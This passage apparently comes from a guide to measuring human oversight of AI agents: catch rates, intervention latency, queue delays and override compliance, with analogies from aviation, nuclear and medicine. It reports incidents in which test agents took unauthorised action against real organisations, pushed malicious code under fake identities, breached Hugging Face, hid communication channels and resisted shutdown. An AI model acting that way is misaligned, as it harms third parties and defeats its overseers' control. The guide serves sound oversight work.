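k = r₂ × (1 − r₁) / (r₁ × (1 − r₂))

To get from 0.7 to 0.8, k is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.7 × 0.2), or 1.71, so a test of 100 threats would have to grow to about 170. To reach 0.9, k is 3.86, which means about 390. The table applies these figures to Ruth, who gets four planted errors a day:

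| Planted errors | Reliability, going by the airport | 95% interval around a catch rate of 62% | Working days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 0.37 | 43–78% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 52–71% | 25 |
| 170 | 0.80 | 55–69% | 43 |
| 390 | 0.90 | 57–67% | 98 |

The results of a two-week drill are therefore a poor reason to send one reviewer on a course, let alone cut their bonus. Hofer and Schwaninger also strongly recommended pooling enough data before judging any individual screener. If Larkfield plants two errors a day to keep prevalence closer to normal, collecting 390 results will take twice as long, and Ruth's performance may have changed by then.

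The number of planted errors needed also depends on how much reviewers differ. Suppose the average catch rate at Larkfield is 62 per cent. If the reviewers' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a drill with 100 planted errors per reviewer has a reliability of about 0.8. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the same drill has a reliability of about 0.5. A sound drill can therefore have low reliability because the reviewers' catch rates are similar, whether high or low.

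As scores at the airport rose, most screeners caught more than nine in ten threats, and they differed too little for the test to tell them apart. In the final half-year, a reliability of 0.7 would have required 189 threats per screener and 0.9 would have required 728, but no screener had seen that many. The screeners may have become more skilled or just learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90 per cent.

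A consistent score could still measure the wrong thing, so Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found 79 per cent of these items. If a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50 per cent higher. For a screener with a 79 per cent chance of finding the item, this would mean a chance of about 85 per cent.

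This is good evidence that planted errors can identify people who are better at catching real ones. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues had found a moderate link in one set of airport data and none in another. But the scores overstated how well screeners did on real items, because they caught a larger share of the fictional threats. Larkfield could use planted errors to rank its reviewers and assume that they catch a smaller share of real errors.

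The airport data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate. The system recorded only total rejections, and many of those bags broke some other rule, such as the limit on liquids. A screener who stopped bags at the slightest doubt would do well on both fictional threats and covert tests. Some of the difference between screeners may therefore reflect how readily they reject bags rather than how well they spot threats. Larkfield can measure its false-alarm rate by rechecking refused refunds, as it did with Ruth's 177.

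### Allowing for difficulty

Reviewers' scores also depend on the difficulty of the errors they happen to get. According to the model that Buser and colleagues fitted to the covert test results, a screener with an average score would find about 82 per cent of guns in the easiest tests at one checkpoint, 61 per cent in harder ones and 35 per cent in the hardest. The airport's quality team reassessed the difficulty of each test after learning the result, so the result could have influenced the team's rating. Larkfield should rate the difficulty of its planted errors before the drill starts.

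Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who answered different questions, expresses the chance of success as:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates strong people from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. Take a reviewer with an ability of 0.5, and planted errors with a set to 1 and difficulties of −1, 0.5 and 2:

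| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expected catches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of catching each error | 82% | 50% | 18% | |
| Errors planted in March | 60 | 30 | 10 | 66 of 100 |
| Errors planted in September | 20 | 40 | 40 | 44 of 100 |

The catch rate has fallen by 22 points even though the reviewer hasn't changed. Larkfield probably won't have enough data to estimate how difficult each planted error is, but it can report a catch rate for each grade of difficulty and combine those rates in fixed proportions. With equal weights, this reviewer's expected score would be 50 per cent in both months.

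Organisers need to know which details affect difficulty if they are to write new errors that are equally hard to catch. Peh and colleagues distinguish features that change an item's difficulty from those that shouldn't. In a duplicate refund, the customer's name and the colour of the boots probably don't matter, so organisers can change them to make a new version. Hofer and Schwaninger list the factors that affect difficulty in X-rays of bags as the object, its angle, whatever overlaps it and how cluttered the bag is. At Larkfield, clutter might be a long order history that pushes last week's refund off the screen.

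Several faults in one customer's file shouldn't count as separate planted errors. Once Ruth becomes suspicious of the file, she is more likely to find all of them, so three catches there are weaker evidence than three catches in different files.

Automated help can also make a reviewer look better than they are. Suppose Larkfield's fraud filter marks 40 of the 100 planted errors in red. A reviewer who refused everything in red and read nothing else would catch 40 per cent. Peh and colleagues use a formula for a similar problem, in which people pass a test by copying an AI's answer:

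P = g + (1 − g) × F

P is the overall catch rate, g is the share the automated help would catch alone, and F is the person's catch rate on the rest. If Ruth refused all 40 red proposals and scored 62 per cent overall, F is (0.62 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 37 per cent. The 62 per cent is still the right measure of how well the desk works with its filter. But if the filter missed a new kind of fraud altogether, 37 per cent would be a better estimate of how much of it Ruth would catch.

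## Measuring how long an intervention takes

Ruth can spend ten minutes on a doubtful refund without risking any money, because Larkfield pays nothing until she decides. At the monitoring desk, the agent keeps working while the reviewer reads, so a reviewer who recognises every fault can still intervene too late. A drill there has to measure intervention latency as well as the catch rate.

### Seven times to record

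Organisers should record when each stage of an intervention ends, because the total time doesn't show how long each stage took. Suppose Larkfield turns its Friday-night scenario into a live drill on a copy of the system, with the same failed tracking feed and three alerts ahead of the warning.

| Event | Time | Minutes since the previous event | Wrong orders so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The fault begins | 23:00 | | 0 |
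| The warning appears | 23:20 | 20 | 10 |
| The reviewer opens it | 23:35 | 15 | 17 |
| The reviewer understands the problem | 23:39 | 4 | 19 |
| The reviewer decides to stop the agent | 23:41 | 2 | 20 |
| The reviewer gives the command | 23:42 | 1 | 21 |
| The agent halts | 23:44 | 2 | 22 |

The monitoring software took 20 of the 44 minutes to raise a warning, which then waited 15 minutes behind older alerts. The reviewer took seven minutes from opening the warning to giving the command, and the agent took another two to halt. If Larkfield looked only at the total, it might retrain the reviewer, even though that could have saved seven minutes at most.

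Organisers know when the fault began because they planted it, and logs can supply four of the other times. Logs don't record when the reviewer understood the fault or decided what to do, so organisers could note when the reviewer first opens the courier's tracking page, or go through a screen recording with the reviewer afterwards. If neither method gives a clear answer, combining the two stages is better than inventing a boundary between them.

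All logs should use the same clock. If the agent's clock is three minutes slow, the agent will seem to have halted before the reviewer told it to. The last timestamp should be the time of the agent's final action, because the screen may show "stopped" while orders are still going out.

At the approval desk, intervention time is measured from when a proposal appears to when the reviewer pays or refuses it. Slower reviews reduce throughput. If Ruth slowed from two minutes 24 seconds a proposal to three minutes, she would finish 160 a day instead of 200, and after five days she would be a full day's work behind. Customers would be annoyed, but the delay would not cause any bad refunds to go out.

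That protection disappears if Larkfield pays unanswered proposals automatically after a day, because a slow reviewer would then let errors through. Waiting can also be harmful when the proposed action is protective, such as when an agent asks permission to block a stolen account.

### Time needed and time available

Whether 44 minutes is fast enough depends on when the harm becomes final. On Larkfield's Friday night, staff can take wrong parcels back out of the packing queue until the van leaves at 01:00, two hours after the fault begins. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* divides a similar window into the delay before operators receive a cue, the time they need to diagnose the problem and the time they need to act. Whatever remains is the margin. Larkfield also has to subtract the wait in the queue:

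margin = time window − delay before the warning − wait in the queue − time to diagnose − time to act

That leaves 120 − 20 − 15 − 6 − 3 = 76 minutes. If warehouse staff need another 30 minutes to find the 22 parcels, 46 minutes remain. If the van had left at midnight, the same reviewer working at the same speed would have been 14 minutes too late.

A wrong email, like many mistakes, does harm as soon as it arrives, so no single deadline separates success from failure. Larkfield could instead decide how many wrong emails it can tolerate. If an agent sends one every two minutes and the limit is 15, someone has to stop the agent within 30 minutes of the start of the fault.

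A drill measures the time needed to intervene, but organisers have to work out the time available separately. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report used a computer simulation of a reactor to estimate how much time operators have to prevent damage to the core. Larkfield needs only the van's timetable and the agent's sending rate to work out the time available.

### How nuclear plants time their crews

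After a fire, a nuclear plant may depend on workers to open valves or disconnect power by hand. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published in 2007, gives criteria for judging whether they could do so in time. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, even if the crew succeeds only once in three attempts. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. One successful drill at Larkfield would also show only that a reviewer can stop the agent in time, and more drills would be needed to show that the night shift usually does.

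The plant picks an established crew at random, without favouring those who trained most recently. The training simulator displays the signs of a fire, and the crew has to notice them, find the right procedure and summon the people who will do the work. Those people start from wherever they would normally be. Nobody may lay out the tools in advance, and the plant uses its minimum staffing. Observers time both diagnosis and action, and estimate the effect of anything they can't simulate.

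The NRC marks four points on the timeline. T₀ is the first sign of fire, T₁ the end of diagnosis, T₂ the end of the action, including a check that it worked, and T₃ the moment by which it must be complete. The crew needs to satisfy:

T₂ + margin ≤ T₃

When the fire could damage equipment at any moment, analysts have to assume it will happen when the least time is left to respond. Larkfield's Friday fault began at a fairly convenient hour. If the feed failed at 00:15, the warning would appear at 00:35, and the reviewer would need 24 of the remaining 25 minutes just to halt the agent, leaving staff one minute to retrieve the parcels.

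The margin allows for things that make a real fire harder than a rehearsal, such as smoke, a stiff valve or a slower crew. In 2004, an exercise with a panel of six experts suggested a factor of two, so a crew that took 15 minutes in the demonstration should have 30 available. Larkfield's reviewer and warehouse took a total of 54 minutes after the warning appeared. Doubling that gives 108 minutes, but the van leaves after 100, so the drill would narrowly fail despite finishing with 46 minutes to spare.

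The NRC says that a factor of two is not a rule. The panel had to rely on judgment because a search found no data to settle the question. Many of the hazards the panel considered also don't exist at a desk. Larkfield would do better to time several reviewers on several nights and see how much they vary. The NRC also accepts that a more realistic demonstration leaves less uncertainty for the margin to cover, which is a good reason to include the usual queue in the drill.

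The nuclear industry has its own standard for timing operators, ANSI/ANS-58.8. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how plants calculate, validate and track the time manual actions take. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, describes an earlier edition as a basis for deciding whether an action could be left to an operator or had to be automated. Plants could rely on operators in a safety analysis only if the design gave them a minimum time to act. Under this principle, Larkfield could not rely on its monitoring desk to stop an agent that could empty the refund account in two minutes, and would need an automatic spending limit.

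### What slows people down

The best evidence on what slows a response comes from cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then signal the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of these handovers in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal, and faster when the situation was urgent. Age had no consistent effect.

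Drivers were also quicker if they had already taken over once during the experiment, so the first planted fault in a session at Larkfield is probably the best guide to how a reviewer would respond to a real one, which comes without practice beforehand. The finding about sound suggests that if the monitoring desk's warnings appear silently in one window, the drill should include some that arrive while the reviewer is working in another.

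People also seem to take longer to respond when they have more time. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites earlier analyses in which each additional second before a collision added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the response time, although the effect may disappear when time is very short. A drill with an obvious emergency could therefore make reviewers look faster than they would be if wrong parcels were going out a few at a time.

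*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles, including an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of studies whose average response times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. In one experiment, younger drivers with no other task needed 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. Response times in real cars, as reported by four manufacturers, averaged only 1.14 seconds, so times from a simulator may not apply on the road.

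Some of the variation comes from different definitions of taking over. Liang and colleagues measure the time until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, not until the driver's hands reach the wheel. They cite evidence that drivers get their hands into position about equally fast in different situations, possibly by reflex. At Larkfield, clicking "acknowledge" on a warning is much like putting a hand on the wheel. Staff at a desk could acknowledge every warning within ten seconds and still take an hour to stop an agent.

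Driving research is a weak guide to how large any effect would be at a desk, where responses take minutes and involve reading records. The influences are not fully settled even for driving. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a newer meta-analysis, found that most of the moderating conditions it tested had no significant effect. Larkfield should treat the list as conditions to try in its own drills.

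Earlier warnings can have drawbacks. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. At Larkfield, a more sensitive monitor might have raised Friday's warning at 23:05, but it would probably also raise more false alarms, and each one would lengthen the queue.

### The queue at the monitoring desk

The simplest model of a queue shows how quickly waiting times can grow. If λ is the number of alerts that arrive per hour and μ is the number the reviewer could handle per hour without a break, then:

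average wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Each alert takes five minutes on average, so μ is 12. At Larkfield's usual 10 alerts an hour, the average wait is 10 / (12 × 2), or 0.417 hours, which is 25 minutes. The same model gives the other figures in this table:

| Alerts per hour | Average wait | Median wait | Slowest tenth wait at least | Share still unresolved after 70 minutes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
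| 6 | 5 min | 0 min | 16 min | 0.1% |
| 10 | 25 min | 15 min | 64 min | 10% |
| 11 | 55 min | 36 min | 133 min | 31% |

Increasing the load from 10 alerts an hour to 11 more than doubles the average wait. At 10 alerts an hour, the reviewer is already busy for 50 minutes of every hour, so a queue that builds up during a bad spell has little chance to clear. At 12 an hour, the most an operator can manage under the industrial alarm benchmark, the queue would keep growing.

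The last column relates time in the queue to the van's departure. After a warning at 23:20, Larkfield has 100 minutes until the van leaves, and the warehouse needs 30 of them, so the wait and the review can take at most 70 minutes together. At 10 alerts an hour, about one warning in ten would take longer than that, although the typical one would take much less.

The model makes several assumptions:

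- Alerts arrive at random and independently of one another.
- Handling times vary widely around five minutes, with many short ones and a few very long ones.
- One reviewer takes alerts strictly in order and never gives up on any.
- The desk has run at the same rate for long enough for the queue to settle into its long-run pattern.

None of these assumptions holds at a real desk. If every alert took exactly five minutes, the average waits would halve. If one broken feed set off a burst of alerts, the waits would be longer. A shift that starts with an empty queue may end before the average wait gets near 25 minutes, let alone 55, but a desk that runs day and night passes its backlog to the next shift. Organisers should therefore compare the model's figures with the waits in their own logs before relying on them.

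The order in which the reviewer handles alerts also affects how long they wait. Suppose one of the 10 alerts each hour is labelled urgent, and the reviewer takes it as soon as they finish the current one. In the same model, urgent alerts would wait about four and a half minutes on average, and the others about 27. This works only if the label is right. On Friday night, the software would have had to rank the alert about a high rate of reissues above the three ahead of it.

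A drill that begins with an idle reviewer leaves out the time an alert waits in the queue. In the model, at 10 alerts an hour, the average time from warning to resolution is 30 minutes, and the reviewer spends only five of those on the alert itself. Even if Larkfield rehearsed that five-minute task until every reviewer excelled at it, the total would barely change.

### The slowest tenth

Organisers should report the median latency together with the latency that the slowest tenth of interventions exceed. The median describes an ordinary intervention, but the harm usually comes from the slow ones. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in their slides on the driving studies, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the averages suggest, and that collisions are outliers among the response times. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions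 with a longer average tended to have a wider spread, so a change that slows the typical reviewer a little may slow the worst cases much more.

With 30 planted faults, the slowest tenth is only three interventions. Larkfield should describe each one, because a single long phone call could move the figure by half an hour.

### Alerts that nobody answers

An alert that nobody answers has no response time, so a spreadsheet will leave it out of the average, even though it may be the worst failure of the drill. Suppose organisers plant ten warnings. For eight of them, reviewers stop the agent after 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 22, 30 and 41 minutes. The ninth is still unanswered after an hour. The tenth appeared 20 minutes before the drill ended, and nobody had answered it by then.

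The last two warnings were still unanswered when observation ended, one after 60 minutes and the other after 20. Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that the true response time is longer than the time observed. If Larkfield drops them, the median is 16.5 minutes and the slowest response is 41, which leaves out the wait of more than 60 minutes.

The standard way to include them is the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time a reviewer stops the agent, organisers multiply the share of warnings still open by:

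1 − (number stopped at that moment ÷ number still under observation)

Five of the ten warnings lead to a stop within 18 minutes, so half remain open. The warning cut off by the end of the drill drops out of the calculation at 20 minutes, leaving four. When a reviewer responds to one of those at 22 minutes, the open share falls to 0.5 × 3/4, or 37.5 per cent. It falls to 25 per cent at 30 minutes and 12.5 per cent at 41, and stays there for the rest of the hour. Because more than a tenth of warnings are still open after an hour, Larkfield should report the slowest tenth as "more than 60 minutes".

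The method assumes that the warning cut off at 20 minutes was no harder than the rest. If reviewers leave difficult alerts for the next shift, the estimate will be too favourable. Organisers can avoid most of the problem by planting nothing in the last hour, or by following every warning until someone deals with it.

A warning that a reviewer opens and wrongly dismisses also has to stay in the data. The reviewer responded, perhaps quickly, but the agent kept running. Organisers should count the warning as open for the whole observation period, because removing it at the moment of dismissal would treat a failure to stop the agent as missing data.

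### Two real timelines from July 2026

In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the times of a real intervention. During a hacking test with open internet access, some AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. One used fake identities to press a public software project to accept malicious code.

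On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the test runs within an hour of the alert. The agents had been misbehaving for more than two days by then, so the hour after the alert was at most about 2 per cent of the time between the start of the misbehaviour and the end of the runs. AISI says that general monitoring found the traffic after the fact, and that dedicated monitoring of the test as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner.

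The malicious code did no damage during those days because it had to wait for approval, and a human maintainer refused it. The agent's attempts to contact people directly needed no approval, so the same incident included both a harmless delay and a potentially dangerous one.

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives a less flattering timeline. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, agents in a hacking test got onto the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July. The latency depends heavily on which events the clock starts and stops at:

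| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---:|
| 27 June: a tool flags suspicious activity in an earlier run | 20 July: OpenAI stops the tests | 23 days |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet | 20 July: OpenAI stops the tests | 12 days |
| 19 July: a new alert | 20 July: OpenAI stops the tests | About 1 day |
| 19 July: the same alert | 29 July: OpenAI shuts down the last related model | 10 days |

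The first response took about a day, measured from the alert of 19 July. But the harm was complete six days before that alert, so even an instant response would have come too late. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion and responded to it earlier that week, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

The June alert is the most useful part of the timeline for drill organisers. Responders investigated it and traced it to agents that were using a software store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal team had seen an agent use the message board a month earlier. The delay came from understanding the alert and deciding what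 to do, and neither stage leaves an entry in a log.

OpenAI took the compromised store offline on 5 July and the agents later got out through a different flaw, so counting all 23 days as one delay would be harsh. Still, the company acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Tabletop exercises had pointed to the same weakness a year before. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, says that the institute's 2025 exercises on losing control of an AI system found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

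Larkfield's drill would miss both kinds of delay if it began with an unmistakable warning and started the clock there. Some of its planted faults should run for a while before any warning appears, and some warnings should look minor at first. For the warnings that look minor, the clock should keep running after the reviewer answers, until somebody stops the agent.

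## Measuring whether overrides are used and obeyed

Override compliance covers three kinds of failure, which a single figure can't separate. A reviewer can understand a fault in time and still leave the agent running, the agent can carry on after the reviewer tells it to stop, or the warehouse can pack the parcels anyway.

Suppose Larkfield gives its monitoring desk a rule: stop the reissue agent if it sends replacements at more than twice the usual rate and the reviewer can't find the reason within ten minutes. A drill can then show whether reviewers stop the agent when the rule requires it, whether they are right to stop it, and whether the agent and other staff obey. Each question has its own formula:

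use = required stops that reviewers gave ÷ all stops that the rule required

correctness = stops given when the agent really was at fault ÷ all stops given

obedience = stops that took full effect ÷ all stops given

Using an override is different from being right to use it, because a reviewer can follow the rule and still be wrong. For example, if a courier's lorry catches fire, reissues will rise sharply for a good reason. A reviewer who can't find out about the fire within ten minutes has to stop the agent, even though it is working correctly.

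The raw override rate is the number of stops divided by the number of warnings, and it answers none of the three questions. Here are two invented drills on a copy of Larkfield's system, each with 25 shifts' worth of warnings:

| | March | September |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warnings | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Stops that the rule required | 40 | 40 |
| Stops that reviewers gave | 50 | 50 |
| Required stops among them | 30 | 10 |
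| Stops when the agent was at fault | 35 | 15 |
| Stops that took full effect | 45 | 25 |
| **Raw override rate** | **2.5%** | **2.5%** |
| **Use** | **75%** | **25%** |
| **Correctness** | **70%** | **30%** |
| **Obedience** | **90%** | **50%** |

The override rate alone would suggest that nothing had changed. Even the better figures are imprecise. With 40 required stops, the 95 per cent interval around March's 75 per cent runs from about 60 to 86 per cent.

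If reviewers rarely use the override, they may have missed the planted faults, or they may have seen them and done nothing. Organisers can tell which happened by making some planted warnings impossible to misread, for example "reissues at three times the usual rate, cause unknown". If a reviewer reads that, finds no explanation and leaves the agent running, better training in spotting faults won't help.

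### How often pilots follow collision warnings

Aviation has good records of what people do when a rule requires them to act at once. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which instructs the crew to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close, and airlines normally expect crews to comply. Like Larkfield's reviewers, pilots have to interrupt normal work at short notice, although the reviewers are overruling a machine rather than following its instructions.

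In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of Eurocontrol, which coordinates Europe's air traffic, used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,176 initial TCAS instructions that lasted at least eight seconds, and could score 1,032 of them for compliance. One method compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the guidance required. Another allowed for the pilot's reaction time and how quickly an aircraft can change course.

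| | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict method: followed | 38% | 55% |
| Alternative method: followed | 55% | 54% |
| Alternative method: followed weakly | 31% | 28% |

The choice of method greatly affects the results at eight seconds. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute when the crew hear an instruction to descend at 1,500. The standard pilot model assumes a five-second reaction time, then steady acceleration. A crew that matches the model exactly is descending at only about 450 feet a minute after eight seconds. The strict method classifies this response as too weak, while the alternative counts it as following the instruction.

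The strict method also classified 34 per cent of responses as opposite to the instruction, a figure Michalski and Drozdowski suspect is too high. But for instructions to climb or descend, full compliance never exceeded 33 per cent under either method, even when the crew had longer to respond. On its page *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, the airlines' trade association IATA recommends the alternative method to airlines that monitor their own flights.

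Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, give another example of how much measured compliance depends on the definition used. Pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of test runs, but on average they complied for 96.6 per cent of the time an instruction lasted.

Larkfield should therefore set the deadline and define a full response before the drill. It could also borrow the idea of a weak response, which would cover a reviewer who halves the agent's speed. Slowing the agent is useful, but wrong parcels still go out, so it would hide the problem to count this as a success and be unfair to count it as no response.

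Larkfield can't use the radar study to estimate how often its reviewers will comply, because pilots get a single spoken instruction and have seconds to act, while a reviewer has minutes, a queue and a page of records to read. Michalski and Drozdowski also didn't investigate why crews failed to follow instructions, so some may have had good reasons. The findings are still strong evidence against assuming that trained professionals will act promptly just because a rule requires it.

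The same recordings also showed a failure that compliance rates miss, because a crew can't disobey an instruction that never appears. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 696 spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes with TCAS in a mode that gives no avoidance instructions. Most of those crews had probably selected the wrong setting. On 1,715 flights, the system wasn't operating. Before Larkfield calculates a compliance rate, it should check that nobody has muted the warnings.

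### When doctors dismiss drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription might be dangerous, and doctors often prescribe the drug anyway. Medical researchers call this an override, but at Larkfield the word means the opposite. A doctor who overrides an alert lets the prescription go ahead, like a monitoring reviewer who dismisses a warning and leaves the agent running, so "dismissal" is the clearer word for both.

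*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average alert dismissal rates ranged from 46 to 96 per cent, and the share of dismissals that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 per cent.

One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows that a dismissal rate by itself says little about whether the dismissals were appropriate. Prescribers dismissed 77 per cent of alerts about allergies and 78 per cent of alerts about patients' kidneys. Experts judged 92 per cent of the allergy dismissals appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney ones.

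*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* also found that doctors often wrongly dismissed kidney alerts. They dismissed 78 per cent of 4,120 alerts, and only 85 of the 289 dismissals that researchers checked were appropriate. The 40 prescribers who triggered more than 20 of these alerts dismissed 90.5 per cent of them, while the others dismissed an average of 70 per cent. Habituation could explain the gap, but these prescribers may also have had more patients whose kidney problems they knew well.

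The choice of cases to check can affect the result. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers accepted 40 per cent of 24,849 alerts about drug combinations. The researchers checked eight dismissals from each of the 62 prescribers who dismissed alerts most often, and judged 68 per cent of those dismissals appropriate. That figure helps show whether the most frequent dismissers are careless, but it may not hold for other prescribers.

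A high dismissal rate can be right when most alerts are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts and found that only 28, or 7.3 per cent, were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked medicines whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so alerts in general may be more useful. A doctor who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right 93 per cent of the time but would have missed all 28 relevant alerts. Larkfield should therefore never report the share of correct dismissals without also reporting the figure for use.

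Inappropriate dismissals can also be dangerous. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and Poly and colleagues report that all five linked inappropriate dismissals to more harm. These studies were observational, so the patients may have differed in other ways.

These rates don't transfer to Larkfield, because a doctor often knows the patient and may have good reason to think a generic warning doesn't apply, while a monitoring reviewer may know only what is on the screen. But Larkfield could copy the method by drawing a random sample of dismissed warnings each month and asking two experienced colleagues to judge them separately, using criteria it wrote beforehand. In the medical studies, such judges agreed closely, with kappa scores between 0.79 and 0.97, where 0 means they agree no more than chance and 1 means they always agree.

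The colleagues should look at what happened afterwards as well as the reason the reviewer gave. In medicine, one of the most common reasons was "will monitor". At Larkfield, "will keep an eye on it" is a good reason only if the reviewer went back and checked.

### Why reviewers hesitate

Stopping an agent can be a bad bargain for the reviewer even when it is a good one for the company. Suppose a half-hour stop delays 15 genuine replacements, at a cost of £4 each, while a half-hour fault sends 15 wrong orders, at £40 each. An unnecessary stop costs Larkfield £60 and a missed fault costs £600. If p is the chance that the agent is at fault, stopping is cheaper when:

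p × 600 > (1 − p) × 60

This is true whenever p is above about 9 per cent, so Larkfield should want its reviewers to stop the agent even when they think it is probably working properly. Most of those stops could turn out to be unnecessary. If a supervisor complains about each one, reviewers will soon wait until they are nearly certain that something is wrong.

Blame also falls unevenly. If a stop delays genuine orders, everyone knows who pressed the button, but if a fault runs on, people may blame the supplier, the monitoring software or the previous shift. The EDPS checklist addresses this by calling for authority to halt a system without fear of reprisal, but a written policy may not convince someone who has seen a colleague get into trouble for stopping one.

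Hesitation can be reasonable when stopping would itself cause harm. Poly and colleagues list several reasons for dismissing alerts, including that the patient had no reasonable alternative and that the benefit outweighed the risk. A Larkfield reviewer faces a milder version of the same choice if the only available stop also halts address corrections for hundreds of customers.

Some people may be unsure what to do. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of research on pilots who did not follow collision warnings, about 5 per cent of them reported no training on the system in the previous five years. The other 95 per cent had presumably had some, so a lack of training can't be the main explanation.

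A drill can test these causes by changing one condition at a time. Larkfield could plant 20 similar faults, then another 20 in which a supervisor phones to ask the reviewer to keep the agent running. If reviewers stop the agent 18 times without the call and 9 times with it, pressure from colleagues is probably a large part of the problem. Larkfield could also compare faults planted just before the van leaves with faults planted on a quiet afternoon, or compare reviewers with and without a desk card that says "You may stop this agent without asking anyone."

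Organisers should also record when a reviewer asks for permission that the rule doesn't require. The agent may still stop, so the case will look like a success, but another time the manager might not answer the phone. After the session, organisers can ask reviewers what held them back, preferably before anyone tells them which warnings were planted, because people who already know may find it hard to remember how uncertain they were.

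OpenAI's 30-minute rule takes some of this burden off the individual, because responders who are still unsure after 30 minutes are expected to pause the activity. Axios reports that the company eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without a human decision. Until then, a drill would have to show whether responders pause at that point or ask for more time.

### Testing whether the stop works

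Organisers should test the stop function before they use it to judge people, since a reviewer can't be responsible for a button that does nothing. TechTarget, a technology news site, recommends regular shutdown drills that use different failure scenarios, measure response time and check that the agent has lost its access. Larkfield could run these tests on a copy of its system:

| Test | Set-up | The stop passes if |
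|---|---|---|
| Partial stop | One run of the reissue agent is faulty and another is sound | The faulty run ends and the sound one continues |
| Full stop | The reissue and address agents are both busy | Neither takes any action after the deadline |
| Queued work | Twelve reissued orders are waiting for packing | Staff can list all 12, and none leaves without a fresh check |
| Agents started by other agents | The reissue agent has handed work to three helpers | All three helpers halt, and none starts a replacement |
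| Lost connection | Organisers cut the link between the stop control and the agent | The agent halts or locks itself |
| Restart | A scheduled task tries to start the agent overnight | The agent stays off until an authorised person restarts it, and repeats no finished orders |

The partial stop deserves as much attention as the full one because reviewers will probably use it more often. TechTarget describes a "session quarantine", which suspends one problematic piece of work without crashing the rest. If Larkfield's version often stops the whole desk, reviewers will learn to avoid it.

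Work in progress is harder to deal with than work that hasn't started. An agent might have deducted a pair of boots from the stock records but not yet printed the label. A sudden halt would leave the boots on the shelf but missing from the records. The test should interrupt some orders at each stage, then check whether the system can reverse them or at least tell staff which ones need attention.

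Helper agents are easy to miss because the reviewer may not know they exist. Each could have its own login and keep running after the main agent halts. According to Axios, Salesforce's stop product deals with this kind of problem by blocking the credentials an agent needs. After a stop, organisers should try to log in with those credentials, because a failed login is stronger evidence than a screen that reads "access revoked".

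Blocking access also doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that AI models have already tried to resist being switched off. TechTarget advises companies to keep the stop mechanism outside the agent's reasoning and instructions so the agent can't ignore or change it.

A partial stop can look complete if nobody checks what else is running. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI shut down the last related model nine days after stopping the tests. A drill that ended when the tests stopped would have missed the other models, though the delay is not evidence that a stop command failed.

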